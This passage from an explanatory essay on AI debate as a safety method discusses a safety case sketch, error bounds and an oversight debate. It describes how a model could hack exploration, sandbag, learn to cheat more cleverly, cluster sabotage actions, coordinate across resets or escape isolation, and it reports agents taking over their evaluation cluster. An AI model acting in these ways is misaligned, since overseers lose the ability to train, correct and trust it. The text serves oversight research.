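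- Train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Build models that hack exploration deliberately, and find out which training methods overcome it.
- Search the model's weights for signs that some further training data would have an unusually large effect on its reward.

The first test can fail for the same reason as the original training, since a Bob that withheld an objection in training may withhold it again. The second can't reveal strategies beyond the trusted model's abilities. Buhl and colleagues expect that developers will need new methods for examining a model's internal workings.

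They still consider this problem easier than detecting a scheming model directly, because the developer doesn't have to define scheming, only show that the model isn't giving up much reward. That helps only if the reward is sound. If the judge has exploitable weaknesses, a model that explores better will find them sooner.

Honest play may also be too hard to find in a game as large as debate. A model may learn something from millions of examples that would take an enormous argument to spell out. An extremely capable model might even use information about the training process to control how training changes it, which researchers call gradient hacking. Buhl and colleagues set this possibility aside by assuming that the system is only slightly superhuman.

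In the run by Kenton and colleagues, the debaters eventually stopped making consistent progress against each other, as one would expect near a local equilibrium. The debater Alice also learned to ignore an instruction to give wrong answers. Alice must have given some right answers early on for the verdicts to reinforce. Training could not have rewarded right answers from a model that never gave any, so the experiment doesn't show that training can overcome determined exploration hacking.

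### Training that continues during use

A model can do well in training and still act unsafely when its inputs change or someone gives it a hostile prompt, as UK AISI's *Learning Theory* notes. Irving gave 80,000 Hours an example from Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot he worked on around 2022. It had learned to answer factual questions without making racist remarks, but when the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. A debate-trained model could likewise answer dishonestly when asked a kind of question that never came up in its debates. It might also have given honest answers only while it believed it was in training.

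The sketch's remedy is to never stop training. A debate evaluates each of the agent's actions, for instance on whether it is the right next step for the research question. The developers update the model at regular intervals, using the same reward as before. New kinds of questions therefore soon become part of training, and a model that would misbehave only after training ended has no opportunity to do so.

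The developers check the finished paper more strictly. They train a copy of the model to debate whether the paper contains untrue claims, hold several debates, and use the paper only if it passes all of them. If a false paper had a 20% chance of passing each debate, and the debates were independent, it would pass all five of five debates only 0.03% of the time. A true paper with a 95% chance of passing each debate would pass all five 77% of the time. But if the false paper exploits a weakness that the judge has in every debate, five debates will catch it no more often than one.

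Under the 2018 proposal, the finished system could answer without anyone debating its answers. Continued training gives up that advantage, and it also gives the model unlimited time to learn the judge's weaknesses. In Google DeepMind's run, accuracy held steady with a critic, but only for the length of an experiment. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano warns that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. None of the debate training runs from 2023 to 2026 kept training a model while people used it, so they did not test this claim.

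### How much harm a few errors can do

Retraining corrects a mistake only after the model has made it. The sketch therefore needs a low-stakes setting, a term Christiano introduced in 2021 for one where a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Let L be the largest loss a single decision can cause, k the number of decisions between updates, and T the total number of decisions. Let ε′ be the share of wrong answers that remains even when training has worked. Ignoring constant factors, Buhl and colleagues' limit on the average loss per decision comes to

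L × (k/√T + ε′)

If the model is updated every ten decisions, the first term is 10% after 10,000 decisions and 1% after a million. It keeps shrinking because the model keeps adapting to its work. The second term stays the same however long training continues, and only a better reward can reduce it.

The sealed data centre is meant to keep L small. The agent could still do harm by writing false research, hiding malicious code in the files it sends out, or escaping. Buhl and colleagues work through only the case of false research. They can't tell which errors the judge will miss, so they assume that every error is as harmful as possible. They then need to know how many bad actions it takes to sabotage a research project, and whether the agent can take that many in one run.

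In a hypothetical example, the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, of which an average of ten (1%) are bad. The table shows the chance that a run contains enough bad actions for sabotage.

| Bad actions needed | If errors are independent | Highest possible chance if errors can cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 100% |
| 30 | Less than 1 in a million | 33% |
| 300 | Practically zero | 3.3% |

The last column matters because a model that intends sabotage would not spread its errors at random. It could take 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others, and its error rate would still be 1%. A low average error rate is therefore reassuring only if sabotage takes many bad actions, or if something else stops the model from concentrating them in a few runs.

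Resetting the data centre prevents bad actions from accumulating across runs. If the agent could leave notes for its successor, three ordinary runs could add up to the 30 bad actions. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset, and that successive copies might coordinate without exchanging messages because they are the same system. Developers also can't assume that isolation will hold. Christiano and Wiblin describe an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster that ran their evaluation.

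The agent could also write papers in which each sentence is true but the overall impression is misleading, and a debate over whether the claims are true would not catch that. Early results on detecting sabotage are discouraging. In ongoing work, *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) found that debate gave little or no benefit over a lone judge model.

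### When one error is too many

Retraining a model after an error is no use if a single bad action can cause a catastrophe. A model that errs once in 1,000 decisions on average has a 63% chance of at least one error in its first 1,000, if the errors are independent. Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably work in such high-stakes settings, where their argument fails. They hope that earlier systems, working in sealed data centres, can do much of the research needed to make later ones safe.

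Buhl and colleagues also suggest ways to extend the argument. The model could propose many candidate actions, and debates could evaluate and correct these before it carries any out. Tools for detecting exploration hacking might help developers create training situations that closely resemble real use, so that less changes when the model starts work. People's errors may also be rarer where the consequences are worse, which would make the remaining mistakes mostly harmless. The researchers are far from confident in these ideas, and they leave open how far honest answers to questions translate into safe actions.

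### Yudkowsky and Irving on supervising superhuman systems

In August 2026, Irving discussed the prospects for such methods with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. They spoke for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference, and gustaf (2026), a LessWrong user, published the exchange that November as *Transcript: Yudkowsky & Irving debate scalable oversight*. Each began by stating beliefs he suspected the other would reject, and the other raised a hand higher the more strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected that current human institutions, or anything close to them, would be unable to align superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed Irving's new research organisation, Resolution, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people can't evaluate unaided.

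Yudkowsky's opening claim is about institutions as well as methods. Even a proof that weak judges can supervise strong debaters would not fully answer it, because a company would still have to choose the right method, apply it correctly, and stop if the evidence became unfavorable.

Irving disagrees even though he is not confident in existing methods. Two months earlier, he had told 80,000 Hours that no method in use was certain to work at scale, and that nobody could yet prove these methods would work even in a simplified mathematical model of a superintelligent system.

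The case for a weak judge depends on the opponent making up for what the judge lacks. In the same interview, Irving explained why obfuscated arguments could remain a problem even with superintelligent debaters. Such a model might be good at finding evidence for a false claim but bad at finding the decisive evidence against it. If the opponent is a copy of the same model, it has the same weakness. A more capable judge would not necessarily help then, because the judge never sees the decisive evidence.

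Experiments can't yet show how often this would happen. According to Irving, models can keep up adversarial reasoning for only a couple of turns before their accuracy drops sharply, whereas people can argue for hours and make hundreds of points. He concludes that current tests don't resemble debates between superintelligent systems.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, differ on how far good behaviour will carry over to such systems. Irving recalls that when they discussed it at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019, Amodei thought a model trained on good behaviour would continue to behave well as it scaled up. Irving expected an abrupt change somewhere past human level, because all the training data and tests would come from below it. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel reports in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting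 people control superintelligence, and that the hope is for AI systems to find the solution. People would then have to judge whether that solution was sound, and the safety case sketch tries to make that situation safe.

### What Resolution plans to do

Irving founded the nonprofit Resolution in 2026 with researchers from UK AISI and Timaeus, a group that studies how training shapes what neural networks learn. Resolution's launch post calls a method like debate useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training can't reach them. Resolution therefore wants people who design debate protocols to work alongside people who study which equilibria training finds.

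One of Resolution's aims is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low with enough training time and data. Such proofs exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to prove one for them. It plans to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, then make real training fit those assumptions as closely as it can. This would give developers a reason for confidence, but the theorem would not strictly apply to their model.

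Irving also wants small experiments that recreate obstacles he expects to appear only with superintelligent systems. He aims to show AI companies, with both a proof and an experiment, that one algorithm fails on a given obstacle and another succeeds. Resolution has a $160 million grant, $52 million of which depends on its hiring and computing needs. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the money will pay for small and medium-sized experiments but no large training runs. The companies would therefore have to find out for themselves whether a method still works on their largest models.

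Resolution intends to use AI systems heavily to write proofs and run experiments, so it faces a version of the problem in the sketch. When a task depends on judgement, such as choosing which theorem is worth proving, AI systems make mistakes that are hard to catch. Resolution plans to filter out false progress by testing ideas in theory and in experiments, but it isn't confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are not scheming. It decided against joining an AI company partly because it may find only obstacles, and it thinks it could warn people about them more loudly from outside.
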